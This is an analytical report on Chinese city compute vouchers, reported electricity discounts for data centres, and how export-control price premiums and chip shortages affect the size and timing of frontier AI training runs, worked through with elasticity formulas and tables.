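In Shenzhen, users sign a rental contract before applying for a voucher. The city's science and technology innovation bureau accepts applications from companies, universities and research institutes that operate in Shenzhen and spend at least 500,000 yuan a year renting compute for large AI models (深圳市科技创新局, 2025). Applicants submit the contract, audited accounts, tax records and proof that the project's leaders work full time in the city. The bureau allows itself 60 working days to decide. A voucher covers up to 50% of the contract, or 60% for a company less than a year old, and no applicant can get more than 10 million yuan a year.

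The user pays part of the bill with the voucher and the rest with its own money. Once the work is finished, the provider claims the voucher's value from the city. In its 2026 guide, the bureau asks providers for invoices, bank records, usage records and evidence of what the training produced. Until the city pays, the provider is in effect lending it the money. The claims window in March and April 2026 covered work completed as early as July 2024, so some providers may have waited more than a year and a half.

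Providers need a telecom licence, a system that logs usage and at least 300 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit computing capacity, or about 300 H800 chips. They also have to be Shenzhen companies or branches, and they can't have ownership ties to the customer. Tencent, which is based in Shenzhen, therefore can't claim vouchers for using its own cloud. The vouchers pay for training and for test runs that check the results of training, but not for serving customers.

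Shanghai lets users apply for compute subsidies directly or through their provider. In *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the city's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委) planned four rounds of applications for the year. It requires an audit and a log of every job, timed to the second. Its sample form describes a firm that rents 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 90 days, or about 276,000 chip-hours. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours, even on the faster H800.

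### How much money is there?

| Place | Compute vouchers (million yuan) | Share of rent | Limit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600, announced in 2025 | up to 30% from the city | none in the 2025 measures |
| Shenzhen | 500 a year | up to 50%, or 60% for new companies | 10 million yuan a year |
| Beijing E-Town | 100 a year | up to 30% | 20 million yuan a year |
| Hohhot | 50 a year | | |

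The Shanghai figures come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). Under the commission's original text, the city and its districts can together pay up to 100% of the rent for up to a year, with priority for young and small firms. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* gives a maximum of 80%, which matches neither figure in that text. Shenzhen's total comes from News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story. Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, limits its vouchers to the rent for the chips themselves, according to its own guide, 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). The Hohhot figure comes from 廉鹏 (2026).

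Tom's Hardware also reports programmes worth 100 million yuan in Chengdu and 30 million in Shandong. Together the six programmes come to 1.38 billion yuan, or 0.15% of Rhodium's estimate of AI infrastructure spending in 2026. At least 17 city governments had promised vouchers while Joe Biden was still US president, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups*. Jiangxi province's planning commission brought in its own voucher rules in August 2026 (江西省发展改革委, 2026). Even if 17 cities each offered as much as Shanghai, the total would be about 1% of estimated 2026 spending.

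### Why vouchers stop mattering as a lab grows

The next table applies Shenzhen's limit of 10 million yuan to compute bills of different sizes, regardless of where the buyer is based. The model costs are the earlier rental estimates, at $2 per chip-hour.

| What the buyer is paying for | Bill (million yuan) | Largest share a voucher could cover |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up's small model | 1 | 50% |
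| The largest contract that gets the full 50% | 20 | 50% |
| Pretraining Kimi K2 | 47 | 21% |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 140 | 7% |
| Z.ai's research compute for a year | 1,450 | 0.7% |
| A run the size of Grok 4's | 7,400 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek's hoped-for annual spending | 20,000 | 0.05% |

A voucher could therefore have covered a noticeable part of the cost of the final training run for a good Chinese model in 2025, but not much of the cost of the experiments behind that run. It would be a negligible share of the budget of a lab that trains at the frontier.

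The cap also means that the voucher makes additional compute cheaper only for firms that haven't reached it. A firm that rents 10 million yuan of compute gets half off the next server it rents. A firm that already rents 30 million yuan has received the maximum 10 million from the voucher, so it would pay full price for the extra compute in a bigger training run.

For small firms, vouchers can cancel the whole cost premium. A one-third discount offsets a 50% premium. At that premium, a start-up that gets 30% back in Shanghai pays 5% more than an unrestricted buyer, and one that gets 50% back in Shenzhen pays 25% less. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* likewise concludes that vouchers can support small specialised models or a start-up's running costs, but not large general-purpose models.

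Shanghai is a possible exception because its 2025 measures set no limit per firm. MiniMax, which is based there, spent $141 million in a year on research compute, all of it rented. If the whole bill had qualified, a 30% subsidy would have come to about 280 million yuan, nearly half of the city's vouchers. The preference for young and small firms makes an award that large unlikely.

The voucher funds don't grow when compute gets more expensive, either. With vouchers covering 30% of the rent, Shanghai's 600 million yuan supports 2 billion yuan of rentals. At April 2026 prices, that would rent about 880 B300 servers for a year. If rents doubled, it would rent 440. Vouchers can help small firms rent more compute, but a city would have to enlarge its fund every time prices rose to keep them renting the same amount. Shenzhen raised its limit per user to 10 million yuan, up from 2024 limits of 3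 million, or 2 million for larger companies, but nothing in its guides links the change to chip prices. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warns that pressure on local budgets may lead some cities to reduce their support.

### Vouchers for using models

Newer vouchers pay for the use of finished models. In July 2026, Beijing E-Town (2026) opened a platform where any company operating legally in the zone can buy model access at up to 65% off. JD Cloud runs the catalogue, and the zone's data system checks the buyer's credit automatically. The discount applies at purchase, so buyers avoid the long wait for repayment. Shanghai offers 300 million yuan of model vouchers, covering up to 50% of a contract, capped at 5 million yuan per user. 深圳市工业和信息化局, Shenzhen's industry bureau, repays up to 30%, normally capped at 1 million yuan.

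These vouchers help labs only by bringing in customers. If Shanghai's whole 300 million yuan covered half of each contract, it would support 600 million yuan of sales, or about $90 million. That is less than 1% of the annualised revenue of China's seven leading developers, and some of those sales would have happened anyway. A 65% discount would raise use by only about 12% at the market-wide elasticity of -0.11 estimated from OpenRouter's customers. Any additional use needs chips, which during a shortage have to be diverted from other work, possibly training.

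### The reported discounts on electricity

In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that local governments had cut the electricity bills of some of China's largest data centres by up to half. Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* retells the report in detail. The discounts were available in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and only to data centres using Chinese chips. They followed complaints from technology companies that chips from Huawei and Cambricon were expensive to run. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) and Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) also rely on the Financial Times report.

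Official rules support only part of this account. In 2024 Inner Mongolia's government promised data centres in the Horinger cluster stable, low-cost power, at least 80% of it from renewable sources, and encouraged them to sign multi-year contracts directly with wind and solar companies. The electricity clauses don't mention a 50% discount or Chinese chips, though a local government could still have agreed such terms privately with a large investor.

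Subsidies probably cut a data centre's electricity price by half at most. Harici gives a subsidised price of about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. If that were half the normal price, the normal price would be 11.2 cents, well above the American industrial average of 9.1 cents. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's description of Chinese power as cheaper.

Later measures rely more on cheap power than on the choice of chip. In October 2026, Yicai reported that Shanghai would offer computing centres the lowest off-peak rate for large industrial users. That helps only during off-peak hours, and a lab would gain little by training only then, because leaving its chips idle for half the day would double the hardware cost of each FLOP to save on a much smaller electricity bill.

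National planners also want data centres built near wind and solar farms. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) suggests that Beijing sees computing as a way to use surplus renewable power. Hainan prefecture, in the western province of Qinghai, has one such site. The prefecture generated 47.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and used only 1.7 billion (National Business Daily, 2026). The head of a company that trains models there calculated that the company saves about 30% on electricity compared with a site inland or on the coast. Where power would otherwise go to waste, a low price costs the state little and needn't involve a subsidy.

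### Half the power bill is a small part of the total

Cottier and colleagues and IFP put electricity at 9% to 10% of the cost of compute. Dagong, a Chinese rating agency, cites an estimate of 60% to 70%, but that is a share of a data centre's operating costs, which exclude the purchase of the chips. If operating costs are 15% of the total cost, then electricity at 65% of operating costs is about 10% of the total, which is consistent with the lower estimates.

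The 17 projects at the Qinghai site have more than 16 billion yuan of planned investment and will use about 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly 9% of the combined cost of investment and electricity.

If electricity is 10% of the cost of compute, halving the electricity bill cuts the total cost by 5%. But Chinese chips use more power. Harici cites experts who estimate that they need 30% to 50% more than Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for China, to produce the same number of tokens. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs 2.5 times as much power as Blackwell servers. In each comparison, the table sets the total cost of the Nvidia system at 100, including 10 for electricity.

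| System | Electricity at full price | Electricity at half price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, which does not qualify | 10 | |
| Chinese chips that use 30% more power | 13 | 6.5 |
| Chinese chips that use 50% more power | 15 | 7.5 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 25 | 12.5 |

A full discount more than offsets the cost of the extra power in the middle two rows, and offsets most of it in the last. It offsets much less of the extra cost of the chips. If an Nvidia cluster costs 100, its chips account for about 43, so Huawei chips that cost 2.25 times as much for the same peak speed would add more than 50. With 30% more power as well, the Huawei cluster would cost about 156, and halving its electricity bill would save 6.5, or 4%. At an elasticity between -0.5 and -1, a buyer would then use 2% to 4% more compute.

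The electricity discount matters more to a data centre that already has its chips than to one that has yet to buy them. It can't recover what it spent on them, and electricity is most of the cost of keeping them running. Halving its electricity bill lowers operating costs by about a third, which could make it worthwhile to run older or less efficient chips that would otherwise stand idle.

### Who ends up with the subsidy?

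A subsidy raises what users can afford to pay, so some of it can go to chip owners. How much depends on whether they can supply more compute.

Suppose a server rents for 100 yuan an hour, and the government starts repaying 30% of the rent to every user. If the number of servers is fixed, users bid against each other until the rent reaches 143 yuan. They get 43 back and pay 100, as before. Users get no more compute, and the owners keep the whole subsidy. If owners can supply any amount at 100 yuan, the rent stays there and users pay 70. With a demand elasticity of -0.5, they rent 20% more.

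For an intermediate case, suppose owners supply 0.2% more compute when rent rises 1%, and let r be the new rent divided by the old one. Users pay 0.7r times the old rent, so they want (0.7r)^-0.5 times as much compute as before, while owners supply r^0.2 times as much. Supply and demand are equal when r is 1.29, so rent rises 29%.

| Supply of compute | Rent | Users pay | Change in compute | Share of subsidy kept by owners |
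|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 143 | 100 | none | 100% |
| Grows 0.2% for each 1% rise in rent | 129 | 90 | +5% | 75% |
| Unlimited at the old rent | 100 | 70 | +20% | none |

Real vouchers reach only a few users. If supply is fixed and firms with vouchers make up 5% of the market, a generous assumption given the totals above, the rent rises by only 2%. The small firms with vouchers keep most of the benefit, paying about 29% less than before and renting 18% more compute. Everyone else, including any frontier lab without a voucher, pays 2% more and rents 1% less.

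China has idle chips in underused local data centres but few clusters that can train frontier models. Vouchers spent at those data centres could bring the idle chips into use without raising rents much, and the chips may suit a start-up's small model. More money for renting the scarce frontier clusters would mostly raise the rent.

Electricity discounts work the same way. Many technology companies rent from independent data-centre operators, which receive the discount first and may keep it. The chipmaker can also take a share. Using IFP's ratio of electricity to server costs, a server that costs 1 million yuan needs about 140,000 yuan of electricity over its life. Halving the electricity bill saves 70,000 yuan, so if servers are scarce, the seller could take the whole saving by raising the price 7%.

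### Can subsidies relieve the shortage?

OODA Loop quoted Charlie Chai, an analyst at the research firm 86Research, as saying that vouchers help with cost but not with scarcity. Cities introduced them while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of their Nvidia chips for themselves and for important clients, so a start-up with a voucher still had to find someone willing to rent to it.

One reply is that subsidies can steer buyers to Chinese chips, which gives chipmakers the sales they need to expand. If the Financial Times report is right, the electricity discount does this by excluding Nvidia chips. Shanghai also pays up to 10% of the cost of building data centres with domestic computing equipment. In November 2026 Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, urged computing centres to give Chinese chips priority, according to Eastmoney (东方财富网).

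The vouchers themselves do little to steer firms toward Chinese chips. Shanghai's sample forms for 2026 list Nvidia's A100 and H100 next to Huawei's Ascend 910B, so a firm can apparently claim the same percentage subsidy for any of them. A voucher may even help a start-up outbid a lab for Nvidia servers.

Chinese chipmakers already have enough customers. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president at the chip designer Moore Threads, said in a July 2026 interview that demand for compute exceeded supply (杨 (2026), *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). Extra demand from vouchers would therefore raise chipmakers' profits first, but it would add little to what they can invest. Even if all 1.38 billion yuan from the six programmes became profit for chipmakers, it would equal only 0.4% of the third phase of the Big Fund.

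## How much would a given price rise shrink a training run?

Subsidies cover little of what a frontier lab pays for compute, so most of a price rise falls on the lab and its investors. How much the lab's training run shrinks depends on the size of the price rise and the price elasticity of the lab's demand for compute. Several published models of export controls include a value for this elasticity, usually through an unstated assumption about Chinese budgets.

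### What published models assume

The most common assumption is that buyers have a fixed budget, which means an elasticity of -1. *Modeling Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the US-China Trade Conflict* (Funke and Wende, 2023) simulates chip trade between the United States, China and the rest of the world. In one scenario, the United States bans exports of 80% of its chip varieties to China, while other countries put a 400% export tariff on theirs. The tariff makes chips five times as expensive, so "for a given import budget" China buys a fifth as many. Funke and Wende treat the tariff as equivalent to an 80% ban and find that both reduce Chinese GDP by about the same amount. If Chinese buyers raised their budgets, the tariff would cut imports by much less than the ban.

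Chinese buyers also spend almost the same sum as before in a model from the American think tank ITIF (2025). If the United States stopped all semiconductor sales to China, American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and firms elsewhere would gain $76 billion, including $9 billion for firms in mainland China. That amounts to an elasticity of -1 if the replacement chips cost more, but we can't infer an elasticity if they cost the same.

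AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 spent around a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. Dividing spending by price gives China's compute, but we need an elasticity to estimate how much the controls reduced it. The reduction is large if Chinese firms would have spent the same amount without the controls, and smaller if they raised their budgets to cover part of the premium.

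IFP used two different assumptions within six weeks. In its October 2025 report on the B30A, IFP assumed that American exporters and the Chinese state would cover the whole 20% premium, which implies an elasticity of zero. In December, for the H200, IFP kept Chinese spending constant, which implies an elasticity of -1, and then added a subsidy of up to $15 billion. At IFP's chip prices, that subsidy would be about a quarter of Chinese spending in the smallest export scenario and a tenth in the largest. It would change the elasticity to roughly -0.3 in the smallest scenario and -0.7 in the largest.

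The table shows how each result would change with a different elasticity. The last row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which applies the same reasoning to American labs. If safety laws added 2% to the cost of training, a run ten times the size of China's best would shrink to 9.8 times.

| Result | -1 | -0.5 | -0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funke and Wende: fall in chip imports under a 400% tariff | 80% | 55% | 28% |
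| AI Futures Project: extra compute China would have without the 60% premium | 60% | 26% | 10% |
| IFP: compute bought as H200s, compared with B30As, before subsidies | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| IFP: American advantage in new compute if China buys B30As | 4.7x | 4.3x | 4.1x |
| Astral Codex Ten: American lead after a 2% cost rise | 9.8x | 9.9x | 10x |

Elasticity matters most for Funke and Wende's estimate because their price rise is so large. It hardly matters for IFP's B30A estimate, which depends far more on whether Washington allows the sale. In its conservative scenario, IFP estimates a 4.0-fold American advantage if the premium is fully covered. A fixed Chinese budget would raise this only to 4.7-fold, while banning the exports and stopping all smuggling would raise it to 31-fold.

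Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expects China to keep about 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027, as smuggling and domestic production offset the controls. He leaves prices out of this forecast, so China's share is the same whatever its firms are willing to pay. Both Dean and AI Futures Project also expect China to pool its compute. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute when AI Futures Project wrote, and a national project would have 10%. That tenfold increase in compute for the largest run would far outweigh the effect of a 60% price premium.

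### A calculation to repeat

To estimate the effect on a particular run, we need the compute and spending that the developer planned at the unrestricted price, the premium written as a decimal (0.5 for 50%), and an elasticity:

compute = planned compute × (1 + premium)^elasticity

spending = planned spending × (1 + premium)^(1 + elasticity)

The relevant premium is the one on the last chips the developer has to obtain. Each cell below gives the change in compute, then the change in spending.

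| Premium | Elasticity -0.2 | Elasticity -0.5 | Elasticity -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | -4%, +16% | -9%, +10% | -17%, none |
| 50% | -8%, +38% | -18%, +22% | -33%, none |
| 200% | -20%, +141% | -42%, +73% | -67%, none |

The two right-hand columns are the better guide to a lasting premium, because the elasticity estimated earlier is about -0.1 to -0.5 in the first year and -0.4 to -1 after three years.

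At a premium of 20%, the elasticity hardly matters. Even the largest reduction in compute, 17%, is much smaller than the uncertainty about the size of Kimi K3's training run, so nobody outside the lab would notice it. At a premium of 200%, the lab loses between a fifth and two-thirds of its compute, depending on the elasticity.

The bottom row is also the least reliable, because the formula assumes that buyers respond in the same proportion to large and small increases. Private firms with an elasticity of -0.2 would have to spend 2.4 times what they had planned, and many would reach their financing limit before spending that much.

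### Three buyers

Suppose a platform firm, an independent lab and a state project each plan a training run that would cost $1 billion at American prices, roughly the size of Grok 4's. The platform firm has an elasticity of -0.5, since it can pay for part of the increase out of profits and loans. The lab has raised a fixed sum and cuts all its compute in proportion, so its elasticity is -1. The state project's run has to reach a set size, so its elasticity is zero until it hits its spending limit, here $2.5 billion.

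| Buyer | 20% premium | 50% premium | 200% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform firm | 91% of the planned run for $1.10 billion | 82% for $1.22 billion | 58% for $1.73 billion |
| Independent lab | 83% for $1 billion | 67% for $1 billion | 33% for $1 billion |
| State project | 100% for $1.20 billion | 100% for $1.50 billion | cancelled |

The state project is the buyer least sensitive to a 50% price rise and most sensitive to a 200% rise, which would bring the cost of the full run to $3 billion, above the project's limit. If the limit were $3.5 billion, the run would go ahead at full size. It is therefore hard to predict how an all-or-nothing buyer will respond without knowing its limit, which governments rarely announce.

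The lab can keep its final run larger than the table suggests if it cuts other research. Suppose it planned to spend $1 billion of its $5 billion compute budget on that run. At a 50% premium, the full-size run costs $1.5 billion and leaves $3.5 billion for everything else, enough for 58% of the planned experiments. At a 200% premium, the run costs $3 billion and the remaining $2 billion covers only 17% of the experiments, so the lab would know little about how to design the run.

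These choices are hardest for start-ups. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, have limited access to compute because of both the export controls and a lack of capital. For a lab with a fixed funding round, the two are hard to separate, since a 50% premium has the same effect as losing a third of the money.

### When the chips run out first

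All these figures assume that the buyer can get as many chips as it wants at the going price. If it can't, the run can only be as large as the available chips can train.

Without foreign chips or memory, the limit on a training run could be as low as about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 60% of Grok 4's total. This rough calculation assumes that one developer gets all the Ascend 910Cs China can supply with memory made in 2026 and runs them as a single cluster for three months at 25% utilisation. In October 2025 IFP expected that memory to be enough for 275,000 chips. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 910Cs, which is more than IFP's forecast for the year.

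Suppose each of the three buyers is limited to 60% of its planned run. At a 50% premium, they all want more than that, so they all train 60%, whatever their budgets. At a 200% premium, the platform wants 58% and the lab 33%, so price determines the size of their runs. A state project with enough money is still limited to 60%.

For any limit, we can work out how high the premium must go before price matters more than the shortage:

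| Chips available, as a share of the planned run | Elasticity -0.2 | Elasticity -0.5 | Elasticity -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 205% | 56% | 25% |
| 60% | about 1,200% | 178% | 67% |
| 40% | about 9,700% | 525% | 150% |

The less a buyer cares about price, the more likely chip supply is to determine the size of its training run. If Beijing will pay anything for AI, as some people argue, then export controls work only by limiting how many chips China can get.

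The table also gives the premium at which a market would clear if sellers auctioned a fixed stock to buyers with the same elasticity. In April 2026 the grey-market premium on a whole cluster was about 61%. At that premium, buyers would get 79% of the compute they would want at American prices if their elasticity were -0.5, and 62% if it were -1. This is only an illustration, because the buyers who stay in the grey market are not typical.

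Licensed chips were never auctioned, and buyers wanted far more of them than they could get. IFP reports that Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. Until deliveries began in the summer, we could not have used a price elasticity to predict how many H200s the labs would get.

### From smaller runs to months of delay

If the developer's runs normally grow g-fold a year, the delay before it reaches the size it had planned is:

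months of delay = 12 × ln(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(g)

In the next table, the first figure in each cell uses the fivefold annual growth of the world frontier and the second uses the 2.9-fold growth of Chinese language models up to early 2025. Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold growth for the leading AI company falls between the two rates.

| Premium | Elasticity -0.2 | Elasticity -0.5 | Elasticity -1 |
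|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3–0.4 months | 0.7–1.0 | 1.4–2.1 |
| 50% | 0.6–0.9 months | 1.5–2.3 | 3.0–4.6 |
| 200% | 1.6–2.5 months | 4.1–6.2 | 8.2–12.4 |

If the premium stays constant, these figures are upper bounds on the delay in capability, because algorithms improve while the lab waits. Suppose that each year FLOP grows 2.9-fold and better methods triple what each FLOP achieves. Effective compute then grows 8.7-fold a year, and a lab that has lost a third of its FLOP catches up with its plan in a little over two months instead of 4.6.

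A lab with enough money but only 60% of the chips it wanted can also train for five months instead of three, a delay of two months. The formula gives a delay of 5.8 months for the same shortfall at 2.9-fold growth. Training for longer doesn't help a lab that rents by the hour on a fixed budget, because the run takes the same number of chip-hours.

The figures become lower bounds if the premium keeps growing, because each increase then slows the lab's growth as well as shrinking its current run. If growth slowed from 2.9-fold to twofold a year, a lab a third below its planned run size would need seven months to reach it instead of 4.6. Cutting experiments to protect the final run also lengthens the delay, because it slows the algorithmic progress that would otherwise shorten it.

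Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A 50% price premium could account for at most 4.6 of those seven months, and for only about two once we allow for better algorithms. The rest must come from shortages, smaller budgets, a late start or a larger premium. AI Futures Project forecasts a lag of three to six months through 2028, but that forecast depends heavily on China pooling its compute.

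### Where the extra money goes

Buyers pay the premium even when they don't increase their budgets. At a 50% premium, the platform firm in the example spends $1.22 billion on compute that would cost $0.82 billion in the United States, so about $0.41 billion goes on the premium. The independent lab keeps to its planned $1 billion, but a third of that goes on the premium. The state project spends $0.5 billion on the premium, which could otherwise pay 1,000 researchers $500,000 each for a year.

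Who gets this money depends on where the chips come from. For smuggled servers, much of it goes to traders. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* points out that a larger gap between domestic and foreign prices gives people more reason to evade the controls, so some of the premium pays for new smuggling routes. Smuggling still has limits. Large technology firms were competing for Huawei chips in spring 2026, while American enforcement was squeezing the grey market, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*.

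If the buyer turns to Huawei, part of the premium covers higher manufacturing costs, so Huawei can't invest that part. AI Futures Project estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 needs about twice the chip area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's best server for the same performance, and so perhaps costs twice as much to make.

Still, more sales should help Chinese chipmakers improve. The best evidence comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of products with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese importers of the restricted products with importers of similar products that officials had dropped from the list at a late stage. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% relative to the others. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related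 to the restricted products.

But imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Patents also don't show whether Chinese replacements were as good or how many units factories could make, which are the important questions for a lab that needs 50,000 working chips next spring.

Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that firms invest more in research when they can sell to a larger market. They worry about American chipmakers losing the Chinese market, but the same logic implies that Chinese chipmakers benefit from that loss. They accept that extra demand may only raise prices in the short run when factories are full, but reply that expected sales still shape long-term plans. Nvidia, which was lobbying for permission to sell in China, went further. In an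 analysis for the US government that The Wire China reviewed, it predicted that Huawei's production and sales "will soar" if Nvidia stays out of China.

Labs that move to Chinese chips can also help improve them, because each lab finds faults that the next would otherwise run into. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, though they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost. IFP accepts that expert users could improve Huawei's software but thinks this would help little if Huawei can't make enough chips.

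The argument that higher prices would drain the labs' funds depends on how slowly supply can grow. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the cost of expanding the stock of compute rises with the fourth power of the speed of expansion, compared with the square for ordinary capital. Under this assumption, which is a modelling choice rather than a measurement, expanding twice as fast costs 16 times as much in disruption and overpayment, compared with four times for ordinary capital.

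China has less room to expand than the world as a whole. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output, measured in compute, to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory. Chinese memory production should grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, cancelling much of Huawei's gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

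SMIC can add processors sooner, and it plans to double its most established advanced production in 2026, according to AI Central. But while memory remains the bottleneck, most of the extra money is likely to raise prices and profits rather than output.

The cost to labs is immediate. A lab that protects its largest run has less money for experiments and staff, and a platform may have fewer chips for its customers. RAND considers the reduced capacity to serve customers more important than any gap in model quality, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers. A platform that can wait for cheaper Chinese chips in 2028 or 2029 may recover some of what it overpaid, but a start-up that has to raise money again next year probably won't.
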